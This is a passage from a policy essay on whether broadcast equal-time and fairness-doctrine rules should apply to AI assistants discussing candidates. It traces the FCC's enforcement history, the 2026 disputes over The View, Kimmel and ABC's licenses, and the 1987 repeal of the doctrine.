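Robert Epstein, the psychologist behind the search experiments, goes further. According to The Nation, he considers a company's power to decide elections a threat to democracy, whether or not the company uses it. In *The Answer Bot Effect*, he and his colleagues apply this concern to products that return a single answer. They argue that such answers influence people who don't notice any bias, leave no paper trail and give rivals no way to respond. Campaigns never see these private replies, so they can't counter them as they would a television commercial.

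This is a good argument for some form of disclosure, since assistants have nothing like the political file that stations must keep. The argument about concentration is less settled. In 2022 Epstein and colleagues wrote that Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google controlled almost all single-answer products. Of those four, only Meta and Google received the letter from Lawler and Gottheimer four years later. The number of companies is still small, but newcomers have quickly displaced some of the old ones.

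Advocates can also appeal to voters' interest in hearing all sides, which doesn't require proving that any company is biased. Feld (2025), of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, told the Senate Commerce Committee that he had spent over 25 years defending freedoms such as "the right of the public to hear diverse views", though he was not proposing a rule for assistants. *A Fairness Doctrine for the Twenty-First Century* (Friedland, 2021) proposes requiring online platforms with targeting algorithms and an audience of at least a million to add prominent tabs marked "opposing view" or "disputed claims" to their most viewed news and opinion stories. The FCC would audit the opposing views for honesty and accuracy.

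Friedland expected critics to call this government control of truth. He replied that platforms could still publish whatever they chose, because the tab would add to a story without removing anything. That reply works for a tab beside someone else's article, but an assistant would probably have to write the opposing view into its own answer, which the FCC would then audit.

Other proposals for platforms are even harder to apply to AI assistants. *Back from the dead (again)*, a history of the fairness doctrine, describes how disputes over bias on social media have revived interest in it. Erwin Chemerinsky and Prasad Krishnamurthy, law scholars at Berkeley, cited the doctrine in suggesting that Congress bar certain social media platforms from discriminating against users and content over political views. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, wanted the FCC to secure a right to reply.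 Both proposals would protect people who want to post or respond on a platform, but when an assistant composes an answer, no outside speaker is seeking access.

Italy has come closer to official action. In May, its communications regulator, AGCOM, set up a working group on protecting pluralism and copyright on digital platforms that use AI (*Delibera n. 127/26/CONS*, 2026). AGCOM's president has also asked for legislation to extend the rules on *par condicio*, Italy's system of equal access for political parties, according to the Catholic newspaper La Nuova Bussola Quotidiana. Setting up a working group falls far short of requiring equal answers, but the group starts from a stricter broadcasting tradition than the American one.

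### The companies' own money in the midterms

AI companies and their allies also spent money on the elections their assistants were describing. In February 2026 Anthropic pledged $20 million to Public First, a group backing congressional candidates who favor AI safety rules, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). Leading the Future, a billionaire-backed super PAC, planned to spend $125 million that year to elect supporters of lighter regulation. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums independently of candidates.

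Anthropic then formed its own committee, AnthroPAC, which can give money directly to candidates. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026), employees would fund it through voluntary contributions of up to $5,000 a year each, and it would support candidates from both parties.

This spending reminds advocates of equal treatment of the worry in 1926 about station owners with political interests. A voter could ask Claude about a House candidate whom Anthropic's donation was helping, and could not tell from the answer alone whether the company's interest had affected it. The nearest broadcast parallel is the old political editorial rule on station endorsements. A similar rule for AI companies could treat large political donations as endorsements.

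The spending gives a company a motive to favor some candidates, but it is not evidence that any assistant has done so. Newspaper owners also donate to campaigns without owing the other side any space. Still, the usual tests might miss this kind of favoritism. Forum AI looked for answers that leaned left or right, but Public First and Leading the Future disagree about AI regulation. An assistant could treat Democrats and Republicans equally and still favor candidates who share its maker's views on AI.

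### The case against any such rule

Opponents of equal-time rules think a company exercises the same freedom as a newspaper editor when it decides how its assistant discusses candidates. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) describes the alarm over chatbots as the latest of many panics about new communications technology. "We protect speech precisely because it is powerful," the group writes. On this view, evidence that assistants influence voters weakens the case for regulation, since a good newspaper influences voters too.

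Lyons argues from history. Courts let the government impose duties on broadcasters because frequencies were scarce, and he sees little scarcity in how Americans now get their news. *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition* (2024) likewise links the fairness doctrine to physical scarcity and its repeal to the growth of other information technologies. A voter who distrusts one assistant can open another in seconds. Reason's *The FCC Wants To Police How Many Conservatives Appear on The View* (2026) calls equal time antiquated even for television.

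Many opponents worry even more about who would enforce fairness. Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center said at a September panel hosted by the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026) that every such medium attracts people in government who want to control which viewpoints the public sees. Paul Matzko of the Cato Institute writes that "fairness exists in the eye of the beholder" and argues that the fairness doctrine worked mainly as a tool of censorship.

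They can point to a recent case. As Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey threatened Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta with a claim of deceptive business practices, according to Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump*. He complained that their chatbots had allegedly put Donald Trump last when ranking the five most recent presidents on antisemitism, though any such ranking has to put someone last. An official who shares Bailey's view of fairness could use an equal-treatment law to press similar complaints.

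A second case is harder to judge. Jacob Mchangama, whose think tank is helping Anthropic review how its models handle free expression, describes a Senate hearing at which Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, confronted Google. Its Gemma model had produced false and defamatory stories about her and a conservative activist. A Google executive explained that models sometimes make things up, and Blackburn replied that the company needed to "shut it down". Google disabled consumer access to Gemma the next day. Blackburn had a real grievance, but Mchangama sees danger in a company withdrawing a product from public use after a politician demands it.

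The pressure continued in 2026, when *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* (Rozen and Godoy, 2026) reported that the Federal Trade Commission had proposed treating answers that reflect "ideological objectives" as a possible violation of consumer law. *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (Fentonmiller, 2026) objected that the agency had not identified one false advertisement or deceived consumer. Democrats have raised similar fears. Sen. Markey's office (2025) released letters calling a federal order on "woke" AI unconstitutional, and Rep. Dingell of Michigan (2026) accused the FCC of distorting the equal-time rule.

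Equal treatment can also produce false balance. If one candidate has a fraud conviction and the other has a parking ticket, giving both the same space makes the offenses look equally serious. Journalists have long argued about this. CJR's *Lessons for social media from the Fairness Doctrine* (2020) describes the dispute as being over whether reporters must present opposing views "even if they are false or objectionable".

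Fringe candidates pose another problem for equal-time rules. Lyons gives an example from California's 2003 recall election, which had 135 candidates for governor. Ten minutes before one episode of a late-night show, network lawyers cut a comedy segment about two of them, Arnold Schwarzenegger and the pornographic actor Mary Carey, because they feared the other 133 could demand airtime.

If an assistant divided a 600-word answer equally among California's 61 candidates for governor in 2026, each would get about ten words. Robert Siebelink wanted a shorter list when he used Claude for that ballot, and it helped him narrow the race to two Democrats, according to The New Republic.

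The comparison with television is imperfect because an assistant has no broadcast schedule and can easily list 61 names, though the burden of a long list falls mainly on the reader. Still, the 2003 case shows how a cautious company might comply. The network treated all 135 candidates equally by dropping the segment. AI companies could do the same by refusing to discuss any candidate, much as Google did in 2024, but then voters would learn nothing about the candidates from their assistants.

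### The case for a different standard

Some people think assistants should be fair to candidates but that equal coverage is a poor measure of fairness. In West Virginia's Senate race, for example, ChatGPT could have given both candidates the same amount of detail only by cutting relevant parts of the incumbent's record or adding guesses to the challenger's.

Anthropic aims for "equal depth, engagement, and analytical rigor" across political viewpoints. This standard concerns how well the model engages with each view, but length also matters. In the company's tests, a model does poorly if it writes a long defense of one position and a single sentence for the opposing one. An answer could still plausibly meet the standard with 300 words on a senator's voting record and 100 on a newcomer's platform, provided it examined both with equal care.

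Lawler and Gottheimer's requests also fit better here than with equal time. The two asked for accuracy, visible sources, published audits and a way for candidates to get errors corrected. A candidate whom an assistant has falsely linked to a scandal needs a correction within days far more than an equal word count. Similarly, States United recommends a feed of official candidate filings, which would get every candidate's name into the answer without dictating how much the assistant writes about each.

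A standard could also be based on what the voter asks for. Chris Johnson, who asked ChatGPT for the most libertarian candidate in Georgia, needed it to apply the same test to every candidate and report the result, even if that favored one of them. OpenAI's promise to leave the user in control suggests a similar standard. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that developers can only approximate neutrality, using methods that suit the context.

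The drawback is that these standards require judgment, and at present the company usually does the judging. Anthropic wrote its own standard, tests its own models against it and can change either. It also spends money on congressional races. Equal shares are crude, but a losing candidate with no access to the model can check them. Supporters of a different standard have to explain why AI companies deserve more trust than station owners did, or who else would check.

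### Where the positions part

Much of the disagreement comes down to six questions:

1. Did the broadcast rules help challengers and minor candidates, or did they mostly give officials and well-funded campaigns another weapon?
2. Did the fairness doctrine bring more views onto the air, or did it make stations avoid controversy? Opponents expect AI companies to respond to a similar duty with refusals.
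3. Does a single private answer influence voters in a way that other media don't? If it does, concentration and secrecy might replace scarcity as a reason for special duties.
4. Can anyone define equal treatment in an answer precisely enough to test it, including in races with unequal records or dozens of candidates?
5. Could a US government impose such a rule on AI companies without violating the First Amendment?
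6. Would another standard protect voters better, and could someone other than the companies enforce it?

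## How the rules on candidates were enforced

The FCC has never monitored every station, so it has mostly relied on complaints to enforce the broadcast rules. An equal-time complaint usually raises narrow factual questions, such as whether a candidate appeared and whether a rival asked for time within a week. A fairness-doctrine complaint required a much broader judgment about a station's coverage of an issue. The equal-time rule requires one judgment of that kind, whether a program is genuine news, and the disputes of 2026 have been about that.

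### From complaint to penalty

A candidate who wants equal time asks the station first. If the station refuses, the candidate can complain to the FCC, and the station can reply. Staff in the agency's Media Bureau then rule on the complaint. The losing side can ask the commissioners to overturn the staff's decision, and can appeal the commissioners' ruling to a federal court. A candidate can't skip the FCC and sue the station directly.

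A station can also ask the bureau in advance for a declaratory ruling, a formal statement of how the rule applies to a program. Much of what stations know about the news exemptions comes from such rulings.

Fairness complaints were harder to bring. The FCC expected listeners to go to the station first. If that failed, they had to name the program and issue to the agency and give reasons to believe the station had not aired contrasting views elsewhere in its schedule. Few people follow a station closely enough to know that. When a complaint lacked this evidence, the staff dismissed it without asking the station for a reply.

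If the FCC found a violation, it usually told the station to offer the time or explain how it would correct the imbalance. The agency can also impose fines, but its guidelines set a base amount of $9,000 for breaking the political broadcasting rules, which is trivial for a big-city television station. Stations still take a letter from the agency seriously because the FCC can renew a license for less than the usual eight years, refuse to renew it, or revoke it.

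### How many fairness complaints succeeded

In its 1974 report on the fairness doctrine, the FCC wrote that it received about 2,400 fairness complaints in fiscal year 1973 and forwarded 94 to stations for comment. Over fiscal years 1973 and 1974, fewer than one in 200 complaints (19 of 4,280) led to a finding against the station.

The FCC took the small number of forwarded complaints as a sign that the doctrine did not burden broadcasters much. The figures also suggest that a listener with a real grievance had little chance of winning. They leave out what stations did before a complaint reached the FCC, such as giving a critic ten minutes of airtime to avoid a dispute or quietly dropping the program.

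Even the few complaints that succeeded could be overturned in court. In 1972 NBC broadcast *Pensions: The Broken Promise*, a documentary about workers who had lost their pensions. Accuracy in Media, a conservative watchdog group, complained that it showed only the failures of the private pension system, and the FCC agreed in 1973. A federal appeals court reversed the decision the next year, holding that the agency should have deferred to NBC's reasonable judgment about the program's subject, and NBC never had to broadcast the other side.

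### How the equal-time rule acquired its exceptions

Lar Daly, a perennial candidate, entered both parties' primaries for mayor of Chicago in 1959. Local newscasts showed short clips of his opponents, including one of Mayor Richard J. Daley greeting the president of Argentina at the airport. Daly asked for equal time, and the FCC ruled that he was entitled to it.

The ruling was a fair reading of the law, though President Eisenhower called it ridiculous. Section 315 then had no exception for news, the mayor had appeared on the air, and the FCC treated a fringe candidate just as it would have treated a major one.

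The four news exemptions that Congress added that September made the rule workable but harder to apply evenly. Anyone can check whether a mayor appeared in a broadcast, but deciding whether a program is "bona fide" news takes judgment, and Congress left that judgment largely to an agency whose members the president appoints.

The exemptions did not cover entertainment. In 1960 John F. Kennedy appeared on Jack Paar's late-night show on NBC. Daly, by then running for president, claimed equal time and got it.

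The 1959 exemptions to the equal-time rule did not clearly cover debates, so in August 1960 Congress suspended the rule for that year's presidential and vice-presidential candidates. Kennedy and Nixon debated four times. The suspension then expired, and any later debate needed a new one. In 1964 Senate Democrats blocked a similar measure, so President Lyndon Johnson, who was far ahead, did not have to debate Barry Goldwater. The next general-election presidential debates were in 1976.

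The FCC could have solved this problem earlier by counting debates as news events, but it had refused. In 1962 it sided with minor-party candidates for governor of Michigan and California who claimed equal airtime after their major-party opponents appeared together on the air.

In 1975 the FCC reversed itself and ruled that a debate was a news event, exempt from equal time, if someone other than a broadcaster organized it and stations carried it live and in full. Shirley Chisholm, a Democratic member of Congress, challenged the change together with the Democratic National Committee, but a federal appeals court upheld it in 1976. The League of Women Voters organized that fall's debates between Gerald Ford and Jimmy Carter, so Eugene McCarthy, who was running as an independent, had no right to equal time. In 1983 the FCC extended the exemption to debates organized by broadcasters.

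Neither the 1962 reading nor the 1975 one was absurd. Minor candidates had a claim to airtime under the first but lost it under the second, although Congress had not changed the relevant words in between.

The news interview exemption grew in a similar way. From the 1980s on, the FCC's staff applied it to daytime talk shows and even to Howard Stern's radio program. In October 2006 Arnold Schwarzenegger, who was running for reelection as governor of California, appeared on *The Tonight Show with Jay Leno*. His Democratic opponent, Phil Angelides, filed a complaint against 11 California stations. The Media Bureau ruled before the election that the interview portion of the show was exempt, so the stations did not owe Angelides equal time.

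Networks came to treat the 2006 ruling as permission to interview candidates on late-night shows. The ruling helped hosts who wanted politicians as guests and viewers who wanted to see them. Among candidates, it mostly helped those whom producers already wanted to book. Congress had written the equal-time rule to stop station owners from picking favorites, but producers now decided most interview bookings.

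### The Mississippi station that lost its license

The best case for the fairness doctrine comes from Jackson, Mississippi. Black residents made up almost 45% of the population in the main area served by the television station WLBT, whose managers supported segregation. In 1955, according to a complaint to the FCC, WLBT cut off a network program on race relations while a lawyer for the NAACP was speaking and put up a sign reading "Sorry, Cable Trouble". A later complaint was about a program that urged viewers to preserve segregation. The station refused to air the other side.

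In 1964 the United Church of Christ, a Protestant denomination, joined local Black leaders in asking the FCC not to renew WLBT's license. Church volunteers had monitored the station's broadcasts to document the complaint. The FCC ruled that viewers had no legal standing to challenge a renewal, and renewed the license for one year on the condition that the station obey the doctrine. A federal appeals court ruled in 1966 that viewers did have standing and ordered a hearing. The FCC held one and renewed the license again. In 1969 the court threw out that renewal, finding that the agency's handling of the case was beyond repair.

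The FCC twice voted to let WLBT keep broadcasting, and a court stopped it. Media Law Resource Center's *Jimmy Kimmel Two* (2026) therefore overstates the agency's role when it calls the case the last time the FCC revoked a license over a station's content.

The chronology also leaves out WXUR, a Pennsylvania radio station controlled by Carl McIntire, a fundamentalist preacher. In 1970 the FCC refused to renew the station's license, citing violations of the fairness doctrine and the personal attack rule, and misleading statements about its planned programming. An appeals court upheld the decision in 1972. The majority based its ruling on the misleading statements, and the station went off the air the next year.

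WLBT's critics won because they could cite a federal duty that the station was ignoring. But winning took 14 years from the "Cable Trouble" incident, even though the case was about as clear as any the FCC was likely to see. The agency did little for viewers until a court let them take part.

### Complaints as a political weapon

While the church was challenging WLBT, Democrats used the same doctrine against conservative radio. Hundreds of stations carried programs by McIntire and other preachers who attacked the Kennedy and Johnson administrations.

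Fred Friendly, a former president of CBS News, reported in *The Good Guys, the Bad Guys and the First Amendment* (1976) that people working with the Democratic National Committee monitored right-wing broadcasts during the 1964 campaign and wrote to the stations that carried them to demand free time to reply. By the campaign's count, 1,035 letters produced 1,678 hours of free airtime. Bill Ruder, who had been an assistant secretary of commerce under Kennedy, told Friendly that the strategy was to "challenge and harass" right-wing broadcasters in the hope that they would find it too expensive to continue.

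Campaign workers had reason to exaggerate their success, and Ruder gave his account roughly a decade later, but it is more believable because he was admitting something that reflected badly on his own side. The letters worked even though the FCC did not rule on most of them. A small station that charged a preacher a few dollars for a half-hour program had little reason to hire a Washington lawyer to defend it.

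Republicans tried similar pressure once they held the White House. In October 1969 Jeb Magruder, an aide to President Nixon, noted that the president had made 21 requests in 30 days for action against news coverage he considered unfair. Magruder thought these scattered responses wasteful and suggested official FCC monitoring of the networks. In September 1972, as *The Washington Post* was reporting on Watergate, Nixon remarked on tape that the paper's owner had television licenses coming up for renewal. Within months, groups that included some of Nixon's associates had challenged the company's licenses for two Florida stations. The challenges did not depend on the fairness doctrine, and they failed.

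The doctrine's defenders can reply that the FCC seldom did what the politicians wanted. The 19 adverse findings in two years do not look like a campaign of censorship. In 1970, after President Nixon made a series of prime-time speeches on the war in Indochina, the agency ruled against his interests and told the networks to give opponents of his policy a prime-time slot. Anyone could invoke the doctrine. A single letter from a young lawyer, John Banzhaf, led the FCC to rule in 1967 that stations running cigarette commercials also had to broadcast warnings about smoking.

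These are good answers to the charge that the FCC was a partisan censor, but they do not address Friendly's evidence about what the parties could achieve by threatening to complain. A similar duty on AI assistants would make such threats much easier to make. In 1964 volunteers had to listen to the radio for hours to find something to complain about. A campaign today could send an assistant thousands of questions overnight and file a complaint about every answer that seemed unfair to its candidate.

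### The January 2026 notice on talk shows

On January 21, 2026, the Media Bureau issued guidance for television stations that limited what they could infer from the 2006 ruling. The bureau rejected the assumption that talk shows qualify as news because one interview on Leno's show did. TV Insider's *‘The View,’ Other Late-Night Shows to Be Affected by FCC’s New Guidance* reported that the bureau named no current program.

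According to MEAWW's *FCC puts late-night hosts and 'The View' on notice*, the bureau wrote that it had seen no evidence that the interviews on any current late-night or daytime talk show "would qualify for the bona fide news exemption". It added that a program "motivated by partisan purposes" would not qualify, and that stations wanting certainty should petition for a ruling. The bureau told stations that relying on the exemption had become riskier. It did not end the exemption for talk shows, although some news reports said it had.

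The bureau presented this as "longstanding FCC precedent". In *Unequal Enforcement Of The Equal Time Rule*, the media law scholars Terry and Ugland describe it as a change of interpretation. Both descriptions have some support. The 2006 decision was a staff ruling about one program, so it never formally covered any other. But the FCC had also told stations that they could judge for themselves whether a program was exempt, and for two decades it had given them little reason to think talk-show interviews were not exempt.

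The phrase about partisan purposes matters more. Under the older test, a program lost the exemption if its producers chose guests or topics to help or hurt a candidate. A host can openly prefer one party and still choose guests for their news value. If the FCC treats a show's general politics as evidence of a partisan purpose, it will have to judge the politics of every show that interviews candidates.

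The first visible effect came in February, when Stephen Colbert put an interview with James Talarico, a Democrat running for the Senate in Texas, on YouTube instead of his CBS late-night program. CBS said it had not forbidden the broadcast but had advised the show that airing it could entitle two other candidates, including Representative Jasmine Crockett, to equal time. Because the primary had not yet taken place, Talarico's rivals under the rule were other Democrats, so a strict reading would have helped one Democrat against another.

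### The inquiry into *The View*

In September 2025, before the notice came out, Carr conceded that someone could argue that *The View*, ABC's daytime talk show, was a genuine news program, but said, "I'm not so sure about that." He confirmed in February 2026 that the FCC was investigating the show, according to Terry and Ugland.

The inquiry continued on March 26, when Erin Boone, the chief of the Media Bureau, wrote to KTRK, an ABC-owned station in Houston, directing it to seek a declaratory ruling on *The View*, according to ABC's *Reply Comments* (2026). The FCC had to go through a station because Section 315 binds license holders, not talk shows. The directive was unusual because stations normally choose whether to seek such a ruling. It also left KTRK to prove that the program was exempt.

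KTRK and ABC filed their petition on May 7. They cited a 2002 decision in which the Media Bureau found that *The View* qualified as a news interview program, and argued that the FCC could not now punish a station for relying on it. On May 22, the bureau asked for public comments by June 22 and allowed two more weeks for replies (FCC, 2026). The law firm Wiley told clients in *FCC Seeks Comment on Whether ABC's The View Qualifies* (2026) that the discussion was likely to extend to the exemptions in general.

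Groups with very different politics supported ABC. *Comments of Free Press* (Turner and Wood, 2026), filed by a progressive group that usually favors stronger media regulation, cited the 2002 ruling. TechFreedom (2026), which usually opposes such regulation, argued that Section 315 itself is probably unconstitutional because it burdens political interviews in some media but not others. RTDNA (2026), an association of broadcast journalists, wrote that Congress had deliberately left the 1959 exemptions broad.

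The Future of Free Speech (2026), Jacob Mchangama's think tank, filed a joint comment with the American Civil Liberties Union and two other groups. The groups argued that an agency may not penalize a company for following the agency's own guidance, and that the 2002 ruling had stood without qualification for 24 years. This is a strong objection to punishing past broadcasts, but a weaker one to a new ruling that applies only to future broadcasts, since a talk show can change a great deal in 24 years.

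The Associated Press reported that the public had sent the FCC more than 77,000 comments by early July. ABC counted "an undeniable majority" on its side (Noveck, 2026, *ABC fights back against FCC regulators in dispute over 'The View'*). People who write to the FCC about a talk show are not a representative sample of the public, and the number of supporters has no bearing on whether a program is news.

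Conservative outlets gave more space to Carr's side. *Brendan Carr Drops Proof* (Curtis, 2026), a Townhall article, presented Carr's case as resting on the partisan bias of *The View*. Two weeks earlier, on July 16, Sean Hannity's website had run *FCC Poised to Rule ABC's "The View" Is Not a News Program*. But the FCC appears not to have issued a decision by early December, a month after the midterms.

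The inquiry may have affected viewers anyway. Tani (2026), in *‘The View’ throttles back political candidate bookings following FCC inquiry*, reported in July that the program had booked fewer candidates since February. Producers can change guests for other reasons, but the timing fits the inquiry. If the inquiry caused the drop, viewers saw fewer candidates and rivals gained no airtime.

### Why talk radio escaped

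Section 315 covers radio as well as television, and much of American talk radio is openly conservative, but the January notice dealt only with television. Carr said early in the year that television programmers had been misreading precedent and that he had not seen a similar problem in radio.

His explanation is hard to reconcile with the FCC's past decisions. FCC staff extended the news exemption to Howard Stern's radio show, which few listeners would have called journalism. If stations had read too much into the Leno ruling, they could just as easily have made the same mistake with the Stern ruling. A test that excludes programs with partisan purposes would also seem to exclude many talk radio shows before it excluded Leno's successors.

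ABC told the FCC that investigating *The View* but not the conservative hosts Glenn Beck, Guy Benson and Mark Levin raised serious concerns about "viewpoint discrimination", according to The Daily Beast's *ABC Fires Back Against Trump Goon’s ‘Unprecedented’ Probe of ‘The View’*.

This is the critics' strongest evidence of unequal enforcement, but a host's opinions alone don't prove it, because they don't trigger Section 315. A fair comparison would look at how the FCC treated radio and television programs that had interviewed candidates in contested races. The notice does show that the agency chose to warn one medium and not the other, although the statute doesn't distinguish between them.

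### Kimmel, Talarico and Cruz

By September, Talarico was the Democratic nominee, running against Ken Paxton, the Republican attorney general of Texas. Jimmy Kimmel planned to interview him on ABC's late-night show. After a warning from the FCC, Kimmel released the interview on YouTube on September 10, as Colbert had done seven months earlier (Venable, 2026, *After The Same Thing Happened With Stephen Colbert*).

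Carr called the episode a "hoax" (Swann, 2026, *The FCC's Brendan Carr Called Out James Talarico*). The equal-time rule did allow ABC to broadcast the interview, and Paxton would then have had a week to request comparable time on Texas stations. NBC had done much the same for Trump in 2024. But ABC was already defending its licenses and its daytime talk show against the FCC, so it had more to fear than losing a few minutes of airtime.

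Two days later Ted Cruz, Texas's other senator and a Republican, gave an interview on *College GameDay*, a football program on ESPN, which has the same parent company as ABC. A group of college Democrats asked on social media why the equal-time rule did not apply to him. Carr said it did not apply because ESPN is a cable channel, not a broadcast station, and because Cruz was not a candidate in the midterms (Baertlein, 2026, *Republican senator’s TV interview passes muster with FCC’s Carr*).

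Carr was right on the law, and the second reason alone would have been enough, since nobody was running against Cruz in 2026. The contrast between a Republican on ESPN and a Democrat on ABC is poor evidence of bias.

In the same post, Carr defended the rule in general terms, writing that Congress had meant voters to make the choice, not "media gatekeepers picking winners and losers". Members of Congress made much the same argument in the 1920s, and anyone who wants AI assistants to treat candidates equally could make it today. The critics object to which gatekeepers Carr chose to pursue.

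### The threat to ABC's licenses

The dispute over *The View* coincided with a more serious one over ABC's station licenses. In April 2026, President Trump called for Kimmel's firing over a joke. Then, on April 28, the FCC ordered all eight television stations that ABC owns to apply early for license renewal, though their renewals were not due to begin until at least 2028. The agency had not used this power in more than half a century and had never used it against all of a network's stations at once, according to Reason's *A Federal Judge Blocks the FCC's Review of ABC's Licenses* (2026).

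The FCC's official reason for the review was a concern that ABC's parent company, Disney, had broken equal employment rules through its diversity programs, which had nothing to do with candidates. But Carr made clear that the review would also consider whether the stations were serving the "public interest", the broad standard every license holder must meet.

ABC and Disney sued the FCC on August 18. They alleged that the agency was punishing them for news coverage, satire and talk-show opinions that Trump disliked, and cited the investigation of *The View*, according to NPR's *ABC and Disney sue FCC, alleging First Amendment violations* (2026). The FCC's *Defendants’ Combined Motion to Dismiss* (2026), filed on September 3, argued that ABC was trying to escape scrutiny before the agency had decided anything, and that a court order would stop the FCC from checking whether stations were meeting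 their legal duties.

On November 25 Judge Loren AliKhan, a Biden appointee, blocked the early review. She found that ABC was likely to show that the FCC had illegally retaliated against it for its speech, and that the prospect of losing its licenses was enough to deter "a broadcaster of ordinary firmness". "This is not a close case," she wrote (Commander, 2026, *Judge blocks FCC review of ABC licenses as commissioner praises ruling*). Anna Gomez, the FCC's only Democrat, called the agency "a paper tiger whose threats crumble" when companies challenge them. Disney could afford that challenge more easily than a small station could.

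Some of the criticism of Carr came from his own party. Cruz had said of the license review that the FCC should not "operate as the speech police".

The FCC ordered the review 39 years after the fairness doctrine ended. This helps the doctrine's defenders, because officials who want to punish a broadcaster can use licensing and employment rules without any balance requirement. AI companies have no broadcast licenses to lose, so a regulator could not threaten them in quite this way unless lawmakers created a license for assistants or some equivalent.

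AliKhan's order protects ABC only from the early license review, and the FCC can still rule on *The View*. Kunzelman and Bedayn report in *Judge blocks FCC push for early license review for ABC* that she refused to bar the agency from all other formal or informal pressure on the network's editorial choices, because ABC had not specified what future threats it expected. An FCC spokesperson called the part of the decision that favored ABC "wrong on the facts and wrong on the law".

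## Why the fairness doctrine was repealed, and what followed

The FCC abandoned the fairness doctrine in August 1987 after it concluded that requiring stations to air both sides of an issue led many of them to avoid the issue. Opponents of equal-treatment rules for AI assistants expect those rules to have the same effect on chatbots. The FCC relied heavily on broadcasters' accounts of what they had kept off the air. Researchers later had another kind of evidence, because they could compare radio programming before and after the repeal.

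### The FCC's case against its own rule

The FCC began reviewing the doctrine in 1984 under Mark Fowler, a communications lawyer who had worked on Ronald Reagan's presidential campaigns. More than 100 parties filed formal comments, and the commissioners heard two days of testimony. The FCC's resulting *Fairness Report* (1985) concluded that the doctrine no longer served the public interest. In 1974, the agency had seen "no credible evidence" that the doctrine reduced coverage of controversial issues.

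The FCC's main argument was that the doctrine discouraged stations from covering controversial issues. The doctrine required such coverage, but the FCC hardly enforced that duty and had found only one station in violation of it. Whenever a station broadcast one side of a controversy, however, it had to air contrasting views. A small amount of public affairs programming satisfied the FCC, and every program beyond that exposed the station to complaints, so a cautious manager would stop at the minimum. Lawyers call it a chilling effect when people hold back lawful speech because they fear the consequences.

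Those consequences could be expensive even for a station that had done nothing wrong. In 1971 KREM-TV in Spokane, Washington, faced a complaint about its coverage of a bond issue for a world's fair. The FCC cleared the station after 20 months. By then KREM had spent at least $20,000 on legal costs, and its managers and news staff had spent about 480 hours on the case. Spokane's three television stations together reported profits of about $494,000 in 1972. NBC spent about $100,000 defending its pensions documentary, but a national network could afford that more easily.

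The FCC also objected to its own role as a judge of viewpoints. The doctrine covered only "major" or "significant" opinions, so the agency had to review whether a station had sensibly decided which opinions qualified. James McKinney, who ran the bureau that handled complaints, told the commissioners that his staff listened to tapes, compared them with newspapers from a community that might be 2,000 miles away, and then timed each side with stopwatches. They also had to decide, for example, whether an advertisement supported nuclear power or was about some related issue.

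The agency thought this process worked against unpopular opinions. One fair example it gave was WXUR, the fundamentalist station in Pennsylvania, which lost its license although the FCC's own hearing examiner had found that it aired an exceptional range of opinion. The agency also cited WLBT, the segregationist station in Mississippi, but that is a poor example because WLBT had kept the other side off the air. Enforcing the doctrine against it would have let viewers in Jackson hear more opinions.

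The FCC added that officials of both parties had tried to use its powers against hostile broadcasters, and that the growing number of stations had made the doctrine unnecessary. Between 1974 and 1985, radio stations increased from 7,501 to 9,766 and television stations from 938 to 1,208. By 1984, 96% of homes with a television could receive at least five stations over the air, up from 83% in 1972.

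Supporters of the doctrine replied that television still dominated the news. The FCC answered that it should consider which sources were available to people, not how they used them. This argument has a gap, since a household with ten channels may get all its news from one. But viewers were using some of the new options, and the three big networks' share of the audience had fallen from 90% to 76% within a few years.

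### How strong the evidence was

The National Association of Broadcasters (NAB), the industry's trade group, submitted the largest block of evidence, 45 accounts of the doctrine's effects. A radio station in Southern California had started work on a series about religious cults, then dropped it because the manager feared the cost of a complaint. A television company in Nebraska routinely rejected nationally produced programs on controversial subjects unless they came from its network. Separately, the CBS anchor Dan Rather recalled that journalists at a Houston radio station had worried about the FCC, while those at the newspaper that owned it had not.

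Critics called these accounts self-serving because broadcasters wanted the rule repealed. The FCC replied that a station that admitted to avoiding controversy was confessing to poor journalism and perhaps to a violation. This reply is only partly convincing, because Fowler had already argued publicly for deregulating broadcasting, and stations had little reason to expect his agency to punish them for such an admission.

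Evidence from the doctrine's supporters is harder to dismiss. The National Rifle Association and a trade group for glass packaging both wanted to keep the doctrine, but complained that stations refused their advertisements on ballot measures to avoid giving opponents free time.

The Public Media Center, which helped advocacy groups use the doctrine, described a California campaign for deposits on drink containers. When the beverage industry began advertising against the measure, the measure's supporters wrote to all 500 stations in the state. They demanded free airtime to respond and suggested that stations could avoid having to provide it by refusing all ads on the subject. Fewer than a third of the stations sold time to the industry. Some may have had other reasons to refuse, but the letter shows that campaigners expected the doctrine to deter stations from selling the ads.

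The center also described an antinuclear group that threatened stations with complaints during a ballot campaign. Within days, every station that had run the industry's advertisements was running the group's for free. The FCC rightly treated this as pressure on broadcasters, but the free advertisements also let voters hear from a side that could not match the industry's spending. The agency had collected many examples of speech that the doctrine kept off the air but had no comparable count of speech that stations broadcast only because of it.

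The D.C. Circuit judges who later upheld the repeal, in *Syracuse Peace Council v. Federal Communications Commission* (1989), recognized this weakness. They called it a "quite valid" objection that the NAB had supplied anecdotes, not a statistical sample. But the doctrine's supporters had no statistical evidence either, and had not explained how the FCC could have gathered any. The doctrine had applied to every station since 1949, so there were no unregulated stations to compare. The judges accepted that the FCC could reasonably infer that the doctrine often deterred speech, but they were "frankly uncertain how anyone could be sure either way" about whether it reduced coverage overall.

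### The legal path to repeal

The FCC was unsure it had the power to end the doctrine, so it left it in force in 1985. Congress had added language about conflicting views to Section 315 in 1959, and if that language made the doctrine part of the statute, only Congress could repeal it.

The agency recommended that Congress repeal the doctrine, according to *Talking Points*, a summary from August 1985. But the doctrine had supporters across the political spectrum. Goodale's *End of Fairness At the FTC?* lists the Democratic National Committee, the American Civil Liberties Union and Phyllis Schlafly's conservative Eagle Forum among them.

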